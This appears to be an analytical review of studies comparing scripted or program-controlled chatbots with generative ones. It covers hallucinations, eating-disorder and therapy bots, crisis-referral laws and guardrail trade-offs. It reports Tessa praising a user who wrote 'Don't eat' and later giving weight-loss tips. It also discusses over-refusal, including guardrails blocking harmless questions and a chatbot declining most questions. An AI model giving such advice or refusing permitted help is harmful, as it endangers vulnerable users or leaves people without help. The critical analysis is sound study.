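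A fairer test would give the examples to both versions and use real patients. This test is still good evidence for having a program keep track of a long form, since the uncontrolled models lost their place even when every question was single-choice. But a chatbot that asks questions makes few factual claims, so the experiment provides little evidence about chatbots that answer questions.

### Customer service procedures

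In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) better isolated the effect of program control by giving two versions of a customer service agent the same written procedure. One version received the whole procedure in a single prompt. The other received one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and a program chose the next step based on the result. In a loan application, for instance, the program moved on to approval only after the agent had checked the applicant's identity, credit and risk.

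GPT-4o played the customers in 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. An agent scored zero for a conversation if it left out a tool, used an extra one or used them in the wrong order. Otherwise its score was the share of details, such as account numbers, that it entered correctly. The results for GPT-4o as the agent depended heavily on whether something went wrong:

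| Situation | Whole procedure in one prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer can't supply a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| Average over the three subjects | 0.564 | 0.717 |

Program control helped when a tool failed or a detail was missing, because the program made the agent stop, whereas the agent with one prompt often carried on. When everything worked, program control made no difference except to some weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score in this case rose from 0.234 to 0.504, but GPT-4o mini's did not rise.

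The scores capture one kind of falsehood, although they don't cover what the agents told customers. Both versions sometimes entered an example value from a tool's description instead of the customer's own, such as a credit score of 700 instead of 720. The step-by-step version did this less, probably because it was given fewer tools at a time. Balaji and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they work for Observe.AI, which already uses the step-by-step design for more than 6,000 calls a day.

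*A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (2025) reports that an online shopping agent built on a workflow graph, with shorter and more focused prompts, was up to 14% more accurate than the basic design. For the company's own model, the share of correctly formatted replies rose from 65.5% to 95.1%. Correct formatting lets other software use a reply, but it doesn't ensure that details such as the price are right.

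*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the airline, shop and telecommunications tasks of τ²-bench. A language model turned each company's policy into a chart of required steps. After each customer message, a second model call compared the conversation with the chart and gave the agent the first step still to do. Ordinary code stored the position in the chart. The agent could still ignore the advice, so this guide controls the conversation less strictly than Balaji and colleagues' program.

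The table shows pass^4, the estimated chance that all four attempts at a task succeed.

| Tasks | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecommunications | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Average | 42% | 62% |

The gain was largest where the order of steps mattered most. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the requirements in the telecommunications policy set an order, compared with less than 5% for the airline and the shop. To repair a phone connection, an agent has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer what to change and check that the change worked. A refund involves fewer steps that depend on one another. The small gain in the shop could be due to chance.

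Kang and colleagues also gave the agent the chart in its prompt, without the second model or the stored position. For tasks that required a change to the customer's account, this never improved pass^4, which fell from 55.6% to 30.6% in the shop. Writing a flow into the instructions is therefore a poor substitute for tracking it outside the agent.

The guide also raised the share of runs that reached the right result through the right steps, from 17.5% to 56.2% in 160 telecommunications runs. The other 44% still had a wrong result or a faulty procedure. The second model can misjudge whether the agent has completed a step, and some runs failed because it told the agent to transfer the customer too early.

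Better training may produce similar gains on simpler procedures. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher pass^4 on airline and shop tasks without this guide than GPT-5.4 did with it. The two tests had different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. The newest models would have to be tested on telecommunications tasks, with and without the guide, to show whether they still need help with long procedures.

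### A test with real users

Simulated customers tend to cooperate more than people do. Joshi and colleagues recruited 62 people to test Genie, the Stanford system, by booking a restaurant, submitting a support ticket or enrolling in university courses. They randomly assigned each person to Genie or to an ordinary GPT-4 Turbo agent with access to the same data. Genie also ran on GPT-4 Turbo, and the two looked identical to users.

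A Genie developer fills in a worksheet instead of writing out the order of the conversation. The worksheet lists the details the chatbot needs, the conditions under which it needs them and what it should do once it has them. For a restaurant booking, the details would include the date and the number of guests. The language model translates each message into updates to the worksheet. A program then chooses the chatbot's next step, such as asking for the date, reporting a search result or confirming the booking, and the model puts it into words.

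This avoids the trouble that the NeMo Guardrails scripts had with extra information. If a customer names the restaurant and the time together, the program records both and asks for the next missing detail.

| Task | Users who reached their goal, ordinary agent | Users who reached their goal, Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| Support ticket | 0% | 80.0% |
| Course enrolment | 10.0% | 80.0% |
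| All | 21.8% | 82.8% |

Only about ten people tried each system on each task, but the differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The ordinary agent sometimes submitted a form before it had all the details, or without asking the user to confirm them. The accuracy of its next moves also fell by 43% over a conversation, compared with about 8% for Genie.

Joshi and colleagues found hallucinations in 16 of 31 conversations with the ordinary agent. They don't give a comparable count for Genie, so the study doesn't establish how much Genie reduced them. Their analysis of Genie's errors covers misread messages, wrong searches and wrong actions, any of which could lead to a false reply.

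In a sample conversation that Joshi and colleagues present as a good example of Genie at work, a student asks for courses that teach object-oriented programming, and Genie replies that it searched but found none. The student then asks about a course called CS108, and Genie correctly gives its title as Object-Oriented Systems Design. Genie's first reply was an accurate report of a failed search, but it would have misled a student who didn't already know the course number.

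On a standard test of choosing the chatbot's next move, Genie raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.1 to 82.5 for banking and from 42.7 to 83.4 for travel directions. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, scored almost as high with Genie. These results, like those of the user study, support using a program to keep track of a conversation.

### A chatbot for consumer law

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether replies are true. It compared five versions of a chatbot that advises Indian consumers about complaints against companies. All five ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and retrieved passages from the same collection of legal documents.

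The plain version rephrased the customer's question, retrieved four passages and wrote a reply. The second version had a stricter prompt that, for example, forbade it to give an address or phone number that wasn't in the documents. Two more versions each added a check to the second. One, the fact-checker, split the draft into separate claims and compared each with the documents. The other, the editor, had a model rewrite the draft to remove unsupported material.

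The last version divided the work among four roles, each with its own prompt. A receptionist decided who should reply, a paralegal asked for missing details, a lawyer gave advice and a drafter wrote documents such as complaint letters. This version comes closest to structured dialogue, because each role could make only certain moves. But a language model played the receptionist, so no program guaranteed the order in which the roles replied.

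Another model used summaries of earlier conversations to play the customer in 30 chats with each version. An automatic detector, also called HalluDetect, then looked for serious statements that neither the documents nor the conversation supported.

| Version | Hallucinations per turn | Chats with any hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grounding | 0.82 | 18 of 30 |
| Stricter prompt | 0.77 | 19 of 30 |
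| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 15 of 30 |
| Editing | 0.45 | 17 of 30 |
| Divided roles | 0.42 | 14 of 30 |

Divided roles roughly halved the number of hallucinations per turn. The share of chats with at least one hallucination fell much less, from 60% to 47%, and a difference of four chats could easily be due to chance. The chats were also short, averaging between three and four turns. Editing reduced hallucinations per turn almost as much as dividing the roles did, so the experiment doesn't show that structure works better than a check.

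The detector is a more serious problem. When people reviewed its output on 115 earlier conversations, only about 55% of the statements it had flagged were real hallucinations. In one case it flagged an email address that the customer had supplied. At that precision, the plain version's 0.82 flags per turn would include about

0.82 × (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.37

false flags. The whole difference between the plain version and divided roles is 0.40. If dividing the roles mainly removed statements that the detector wrongly flags, almost all of the apparent improvement could vanish. If the detector was wrong equally often about both versions, the improvement would be real. Anaokar and colleagues validated it only on conversations with the plain version, so their data can't settle the matter.

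The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue flow. The plain version's prompt already laid out a conversation in seven steps, including when to ask for details and when to offer a draft. The other version differed in giving each role separate instructions. The paralegal's instructions also ruled out legal advice, so its replies should contain fewer claims that could be wrong. This may be a sensible way to avoid errors, but it doesn't make the advice more accurate.

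*Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* describes a chatbot for patients with a long-term catheter, a thin tube that runs from a vein in the arm to near the heart. One version combined extra training, retrieved documents and a dialogue flow. Specialist nurses who didn't know which version they were reading preferred it 79% of the time. They judged whether replies were acceptable, including how easy the advice was to act on, so they may have preferred some replies for reasons other than accuracy. Because the preferred version combined three methods, its advantage over single-method designs can't be credited to the dialogue flow alone.

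In *Comparative Analysis of Chatbot Systems*, Xu, Wan and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 0% for Tidio, which they classify as rule-based, and 18.7% for GPT-4o. But they barely describe how they tested Tidio, and they attribute both figures partly to other publications, including a general IBM web page about chatbots. Even a correct zero would mean little, because a prepared text can also be false, as Air Canada's probably was.

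### The tests compared

| Design | Comparison | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails flows, Rebedea and colleagues | Five models on 231 banking messages | Best model found the right canonical form for 77% (exact) or 82% (similar) | No version without flows, and no test of truth |
| NeMo Guardrails hallucination check, Rebedea and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with and without the check | Success on false-premise questions rose from 65% to 95% | Only 20 questions, none answerable; no flows involved |
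| NeMo Guardrails booking scripts, Joshi and colleagues | Two scripts, four opening messages | 33 of 80 attempts succeeded | Developers of a rival system wrote the scripts |
| Program-controlled medical interview, Liu and colleagues | One prompt for the whole interview | 46.73% fewer turns; more answers recorded correctly on long forms | Only the controlled version had retrieved examples |
| One step at a time, Balaji and colleagues | Same procedure in one prompt | GPT-4o's score rose from 0.564 to 0.717 | Measures procedure, with simulated customers |
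| Workflow graph for online shopping, *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* | Basic agent design | Accuracy up by as much as 14% | Largest gain was in formatting |
| Guide that tracks a chart of steps, Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 without the guide | Average pass^4 rose from 42% to 62% | Little gain in the shop; measures task success |
| Genie worksheets, Joshi and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo with the same data | Users reaching their goal rose from 21.8% to 82.8% | No count of Genie's own hallucinations |
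| Divided roles in consumer law, Anaokar and colleagues | Plain grounding and three other versions | Hallucinations per turn fell from 0.82 to 0.42 | 30 short chats per version; about 45% of the detector's flags were wrong |
| Dialogue flow for catheter care, *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* | Single-method designs | Nurses preferred the combined version 79% of the time | Measures preference and combines three methods |
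| Rule-based Tidio, Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o and three other systems | 0% hallucinations, against 18.7% for GPT-4o | Unclear test and sources |

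## Tests of whether structured dialogue prevents harmful and biased replies

Two mental health chatbots, Tessa and Woebot, existed in both scripted and generative versions, so they offer the closest comparison of how often each design harms people. A scripted chatbot can't give advice that nobody prepared, but it may misunderstand a dangerous message and reply with cheerful praise. Both comparisons are small, and neither tests a script against unrestricted chat. There is even less evidence about bias.

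### Tessa's scripted version

The chatbot Tessa delivered Body Positive, an eight-session programme to prevent eating disorders in women aged 18 to 30. Researchers wrote the conversations, and the company X2AI, also known as Cass, supplied the software. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed 52,129 messages from 2,409 users to look for bad replies.

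Some of the worst replies praised users. When Tessa asked users to name a small healthy eating goal, one answered "Don't eat," and Tessa told the user to "take a moment to pat yourself on the back". Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight, and Tessa replied that it was awesome she could recall feeling confident. Both replies look harmless without the users' messages, so a lawyer or doctor who read only the script would probably have approved them.

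The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. Someone who wrote "Don't eat" would now be thanked for thinking about the question, but would still get no warning, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They also used software to sort messages into positive, negative and unsure, so that each kind could get its own reply. The software misclassified some messages, and once took "No, sorry" for a yes.

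Tessa could also raise false alarms. One user wrote that she would remember she was "only hurting" herself by criticising her body. The phrase set off the crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation kept looping until she gave up and left. The researchers kept the module on in case it caught a real emergency.

Reading the conversations took the team at most 60 hours over six months. After many repairs, they found only minor errors in the last 26,305 messages. They were judging their own work without a fixed standard, so this is weak evidence that Tessa had become safe. But their work does show that a small team can inspect and repair a script with little effort.

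### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa suggested "healthy eating habits" and then gave her tips on losing weight, including a calorie limit and a weekly target. Such advice is common in diet programmes but can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

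The people responsible gave different explanations:

- **The researchers.** Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said that their version could use only prewritten replies. After reading Maxwell's conversation, she concluded that Tessa appeared to be improvising with AI-generated text, according to WMAR 2 News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*.
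- **The charity.** NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had changed Tessa without the charity's knowledge or approval. In a statement that Cheddar News' *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* quotes, NEDA said the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming".
- **The company.** Michiel Rauws, who founded and ran Cass, said the company had added a generative question-and-answer feature in a 2022 upgrade, and that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson told VentureBeat that Cass had also reported unusual activity, possibly an attack by malicious users or bots, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

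NEDA and Cass agree that Tessa could generate new answers by then, but disagree about who approved the change. The generative feature is the most likely source of the advice.

An earlier complaint makes the scripted version look less safe. In October 2022, Tessa urged Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, to eat fruit instead of "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this text was scripted, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. If both are right, someone else had added dieting advice to a script that specialists had designed to exclude it.

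Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, conclude that test results for one version of a chatbot may not hold after an upgrade. Researchers had tested a version of NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, in a clinical trial, but NEDA's users were talking to a different version. Sharp and colleagues also argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cite its misplaced praise as evidence. Chan and colleagues call Tessa a hybrid because it used AI to detect the tone of messages and signs of suicidal behaviour. But the praise is poor evidence that Tessa wasn't rule-based, since it was a standard prewritten text and the team used the tone detection to fix it.

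Tessa's history doesn't provide a failure rate for either version. Chan and colleagues give examples of bad replies but don't count them, and the evidence against the generative version consists of a few people's screenshots.

### The Woebot trial

Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning a negative thought. In October 2023 its maker, Woebot Health, began a randomised trial of two research versions, one with prewritten replies and one that used a language model. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 160 adults who used one version or the other for two weeks.

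The generative version was itself a structured dialogue. It asked how the user felt, summarised the problem, checked the summary with the user and then started one of two exercises. The language model worked inside this sequence, and every message passed through several controls:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. If it found any, the message never reached the language model, and the user could open a list of helplines.
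2. A second classifier caught off-topic messages, and the program steered the user back to the current question.
3. The prompt gave the model rules that clinicians had helped to write, such as not to diagnose and not to give medical advice.
4. Microsoft's content filter screened both the prompt and the draft reply for hateful, sexual and self-harm content.
5. A program checked the format of the draft and searched it for banned words.

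The trial therefore compared fixed wording with generated wording inside much the same structure, and didn't test free chat. The 81 participants in the generative group had about 267 exchanges each with Woebot, but the model produced only 2,207 replies in total, or about 27 per participant. If each exchange included one reply, roughly nine in ten replies were prewritten.

| Outcome | Generative version | Rules-based version |
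|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 79 |
| Serious or device-related adverse events | 0 | 0 |
| Generated replies that broke a rule | 0 of 2,207 | none generated |
| Summaries of a problem that users accepted as accurate | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Felt more comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 62% | 66% |

The two versions of Woebot differed most in how well they understood users. The rules-based version got the user's problem wrong 31% of the time, and the generative version 2%. Campellone and colleagues didn't recruit enough people to test for differences between the groups, but this gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even if each participant counts as only one observation. Misunderstandings like these can lead to harm, as when Tessa failed to understand a user and praised her for not eating. Still, the measure relies on users agreeing with a summary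 of their problem, and a model can usually get that agreement by fluently repeating their own words.

### What zero failures can rule out

Two members of the company's staff read each generated reply and checked whether it gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. None did. If replies are independent, the highest failure rate p that would still produce no failures 5% of the time satisfies

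(1 − p)²²⁰⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14%.

The result is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 740 replies. At that rate, a service that sent a million such replies a month would have around 1,400 failures a month.

However, replies to the same user aren't independent. The reviewers marked four replies as undesirable although they broke no rule, and three of these went to one user in one session. Counting users instead of replies gives a weaker guarantee. Even with no failures among 81 users, up to 3.6% of users could still encounter one in two weeks.

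The rules also left out some kinds of harm. The fourth undesirable reply went to a user who had said only that they were hungover. Woebot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This reply could encourage someone with an alcohol problem, but it counted as a pass. Campellone and colleagues say the review found no safety-related hallucination, but none of the four rules covered whether statements were true.

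The trial included few people at high risk because it excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. About a quarter of the generative group wrote at least one message that the crisis classifier flagged, but the model never saw those messages. The absence of harmful replies in the trial is therefore weak evidence of how the model would have answered them.

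All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health, which had an interest in showing that its generative version was safe. An outside firm recruited and randomised the participants, but company staff wrote the rules and graded the replies.

The Woebot trial used the language model text-davinci-003. In the 2023 tests of NeMo Guardrails, this model blocked 24% of harmful prompts by itself and 97% with moderation checks. Woebot's controls may have helped in a similar way, but the trial can't show which of them mattered. Campellone and colleagues suggest a study that removes the controls one at a time.

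Woebot Health never released the generative version to the public. It retired its app on June 30, 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had reported in April. In *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Aguilar (2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the Food and Drug Administration's requirements. Those requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, and the agency had given developers no guidance on testing that technology. Golden and Aboujaoude think a wider preference for generative products also contributed to the closure. Neither explanation suggests that the scripts had harmed anyone.

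### Safeguards in other mental health chatbots

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of 21 mental health chatbots. The most common safeguard, used in 12 of them, was extra training on selected material such as therapy transcripts. Nine relied on instructions in the prompt, alone or with other measures. Only about five placed the model inside a rule-based sequence, as Woebot did.

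One of these, a student assistant, used a separate program to recognise dangerous topics. When a student mentioned suicide or self-harm, the assistant bypassed ChatGPT and displayed a prepared reply with crisis lines. ChatGPT handled only the lower-risk conversations.

A fixed order of questions doesn't by itself prevent harmful replies. HopeBot, a chatbot from University College London, asked the questions from a standard depression questionnaire in a set order, and its prompt discouraged it from leaving the script. When testers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it offered general reassurance and didn't direct them to emergency care.

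Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection "appeared to consistently outperform" simpler ones. The reviewed studies can't establish this, because they tested different chatbots on different people and looked for harm with varying care. A chatbot will seem safer if its developers don't look for harm. Only two studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined them.

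The two trials that did monitor adverse events, Woebot's and one of a chatbot called Therabot, illustrate the problem. Therabot held open-ended conversations, and the clinicians supervising it had to correct it 13 times, for example after it gave medical advice. That sounds worse than Woebot's zero. But Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each. If half of the trial's 210 participants used the chatbot while the rest waited, they sent about 27,000 messages, and

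13 / 27,300 ≈ 0.05%.

This is lower than 0.14%, a rate that Woebot's result doesn't rule out. The two teams also counted different things, so the trials don't show that the more structured chatbot was safer.

Few researchers have measured what a single safeguard contributes. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested one check by itself. Clinicians wrote 100 conversations between users and an AI therapist, some with obvious dangers and others with subtle ones, and GPT-5 checked them for eight kinds of problem. It identified all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. It caught only 17 of the 23 cases in which the AI therapist had responded badly to such signs.

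The results suggest that using prepared replies in a crisis works better than checking the model's drafts, although the sample is small and the conversations are invented. GPT-5 recognised every time that the user was in danger, which is all that is needed to switch to a prepared reply. Checking a draft means judging whether the model responded well, and GPT-5 got this wrong in about a quarter of the bad cases.

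### Crisis replies required by law

Some American states now require certain chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must provide a notice that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The law took effect in January 2026, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

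The law specifies what a chatbot must do but leaves the wording to the operator, so either a script or a model can satisfy it. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so a bank's customer-service chatbot would not break this law if it answered "I can't go on. What happens to my debts if I die?" with a paragraph about estates.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal messages and refer users to help, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. Oregon's law goes further than most by requiring the chatbot to intervene again, in a way that reflects clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

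Chatbots already recommend outside help in their first reply almost every time, at least when the danger is explicit. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a statement such as "I have thought about killing myself," and the chatbots did so 99.7% of the time. The chatbots had no developer instructions, so this behaviour came from the models and not from a script added to comply with the law. In an earlier test, *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a suicidal user a specific emergency number.

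The near-perfect rate may not apply to less explicit messages. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which used more varied prompts, judged that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the necessary referrals.

The chatbots differed much more once the simulated user declined help. Nepal and colleagues had the user refuse up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept recommending it through all ten. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

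A chatbot can keep urging a user to seek help and still give poor care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models seldom repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help also asked what was holding the user back.

### Whether people act on a referral

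A script can ask the same question every time. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that followed fixed rules. It confirmed that the user was in distress, offered crisis services, asked why the user might not contact them and answered each reason with a prepared text. For example, someone who chose "I can handle it on my own" saw two screens about that belief.

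The researchers tried it for two weeks with 74 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. It appeared 221 times to 36 of them, who responded 87% of the time. None reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reasons they gave were that the services wouldn't help, that they wanted to cope by themselves, or that calling took too much time or effort.

The result is discouraging but not conclusive. ResourceBot appeared whenever someone rated their suicidal intent above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, so many of the participants may not have needed a crisis line at that moment. The study had no comparison group, and with 36 people, a true rate of up to about 8% could produce a zero. Coppersmith and colleagues also cite a large earlier trial in which a similar script, used once, was associated with a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. That script was designed to change people's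 reasons for not calling, which SB 243 doesn't require a chatbot to do.

A chatbot that only refers people to a helpline can also put them off. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI in a mental health crisis, one respondent described a chatbot that "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The respondent went to sleep frustrated, without calling.

People at greater risk of suicide seem to want referrals less. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people to rank six possible replies to a message about suicide. The reply that acknowledged the message and then showed crisis resources ranked first overall. The researchers also scored how strongly each person preferred the three replies that referred the user elsewhere over the three that continued the conversation, with zero meaning no preference. The average was +1.30 among people with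 no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of risk.

These are preferences, and a reply that people dislike may still save lives. California's data won't show soon whether such replies do. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals their chatbots issued, but they don't have to report whether anyone used the referrals or was safer as a result.

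### Equal wording and unequal recognition

Golden and Aboujaoude cite a comparison of four widely used language models that found racial bias in their psychiatric diagnoses and treatment recommendations. Prepared recommendations would avoid this bias only if the chatbot recognised each problem equally well for everyone.

Suppose a crisis classifier catches 95% of suicidal messages in standard English but 85% of those in a dialect that a tenth of users write. Everyone it catches sees the same helpline, yet it misses dialect speakers three times as often. Its overall accuracy is

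0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.94, or 94%,

so a developer who looks only at the average would hardly notice. Finding the gap wouldn't take a large study. With about 140 suicidal messages from each group, a test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it.

Neither Tessa's nor Woebot's researchers report such a test. Chan and colleagues had no demographic data for most of Tessa's users. Campellone and colleagues did, and 47 of their 160 participants were Black, but they report the accuracy of Woebot's summaries only for each version as a whole. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 chatbots and found that only a few developers had adapted theirs to a particular culture or checked how well it worked for different groups. The claim that structured dialogue reduces bias therefore rests on how these systems work, not on measured results.

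Woebot's three Spanish replies show how the goals can conflict. A user answered a question with "bien", and the model continued in Spanish. The reviewers marked this as undesirable because the model had assumed the user was fluent. For a Spanish speaker, however, the switch might be fairer. The trial admitted only people who could read and write English, so it couldn't show whether the crisis classifier would recognise a suicidal message in Spanish.

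Free chatbots also have language gaps. In the election audit, their accuracy was 71% in English but 55% in Spanish. A developer could close part of such a gap by having someone translate and review each prepared reply, but the chatbot would still have to recognise the question in Spanish.

A script can also be biased even if it gives every user the same replies. Ostroff objected that Tessa's advice about snacks disparaged fat people, and she said it made no difference whether a script or a model had produced it. A test that compares replies to different users would not detect this kind of bias.

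Identical replies may not be the right goal, since a veteran and a transgender teenager may need different crisis lines. The app that ran ResourceBot listed services for veterans and for transgender people alongside the general ones and let users choose, so it didn't have to infer which group anyone belonged to.

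## What control costs in usefulness, wrongful refusals and delay

A chatbot that declines every question makes no false statements but is useless, so a chatbot's error rate means little without the share of questions it answers. In the Japanese cancer test, the only chatbot without hallucinations declined 40 of the 62 questions.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 questions. A free-form chatbot answers 900 of them and gets 5% of its answers wrong. A restricted one answers 500 and gets 2% wrong.

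| Chatbot | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 855 | 45 | 100 |
| Restricted | 490 | 10 | 500 |

The restricted chatbot gives 35 fewer wrong answers but also 365 fewer right ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more damage than about ten right answers do good. That is unlikely for questions about opening hours but plausible for questions about the deadline to dispute a card payment. The table also doesn't show what the 500 unanswered customers do next. Some will call the bank, and others will ask a general-purpose chatbot that has less information about the bank's rules.

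Refusal rates can also differ by language. In Gardner's election audit, questions in Spanish went unanswered more than twice as often as the same questions in English. An average refusal rate would hide this difference.

### Why most blocked messages can be harmless

In 2023 tests by Rebedea and colleagues, the best configuration of checks blocked about 99% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Suppose the bank installs a guardrail with these rates and receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The guardrail would block 99 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones (2% of 9,900), so two-thirds of the messages it blocked would be harmless.

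Now suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 messages are harmful. The guardrail stops about 10 harmful messages and 200 harmless ones, and 95% of its blocks are mistakes. It works exactly as well as before, but there is less harm to find. In general, the share of blocks that are mistakes is

f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + ch],

where h is the share of messages that are harmful, c the share of those that the guardrail catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it blocks. To keep mistakes below half of all blocks, f can't be much larger than h. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the guardrail needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. A test on 100 harmless prompts, like the one in 2023, is far too small to confirm such a rate.

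The example also counts harmful prompts that GPT-3.5 blocked without any checks as successes for the guardrail. The checks would stop only about six more harmful messages out of 100, while blocking 198 harmless ones, or about 33 for each additional harmful message stopped.

Developers can set different balances between catching harmful queries and blocking harmless ones. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports tests of guardrails on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small model from Meta, caught 98.6% of the harmful queries and blocked 7.4% of the harmless questions. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 46% and blocked 0.2%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

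| Guardrail | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 1 | 733 | 88% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 54 | 20 | 30% |

A hospital might accept 733 false alarms to avoid another 53 dangerous exchanges, particularly if blocked messages go to a nurse. If the chatbot only refuses, 733 patients with ordinary questions get no help.

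### A test of many guardrails

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared commercial moderation services, small classifiers and general language models instructed to act as moderators. Some of the harmless test prompts were everyday requests from public collections, and others only sounded harmful, as medical and legal questions often do. Five further collections contained attacks, including disguised harmful requests and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions.

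The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures: how many of the guardrail's labels are right, and how many of the relevant prompts it finds. On a collection that contains only harmless prompts, a guardrail that lets through a share s of them scores

F1 = 2s / (1 + s).

This lets readers convert the scores into approximate false-alarm rates. The table gives these rates for PHTest, a collection of suspicious-looking prompts meant to be harmless, assuming that all of them are. The attack scores are for SAGE, a collection of harmful prompts.

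| Guardrail | Score on PHTest | Harmless prompts blocked | Score on SAGE | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0% | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 0.975 | 5% | 0.940 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 0.963 | 7% | 0.925 | 0.58 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.928 | 13% | 0.978 | 1.02 |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.920 | 15% | 0.904 | 0.05 |
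| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to reason | 0.857 | 25% | 0.986 | 7.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to reason | 0.821 | 30% | 0.983 | 1.84 |

Azure's perfect score on PHTest means little, because it also let through almost every harmful prompt in SAGE. The Gemini comparison shows the trade-off most clearly, because only the instructions changed. When Gemini was told to reason step by step before deciding, it caught more attacks, but it blocked four times as many harmless prompts and took three times as long.

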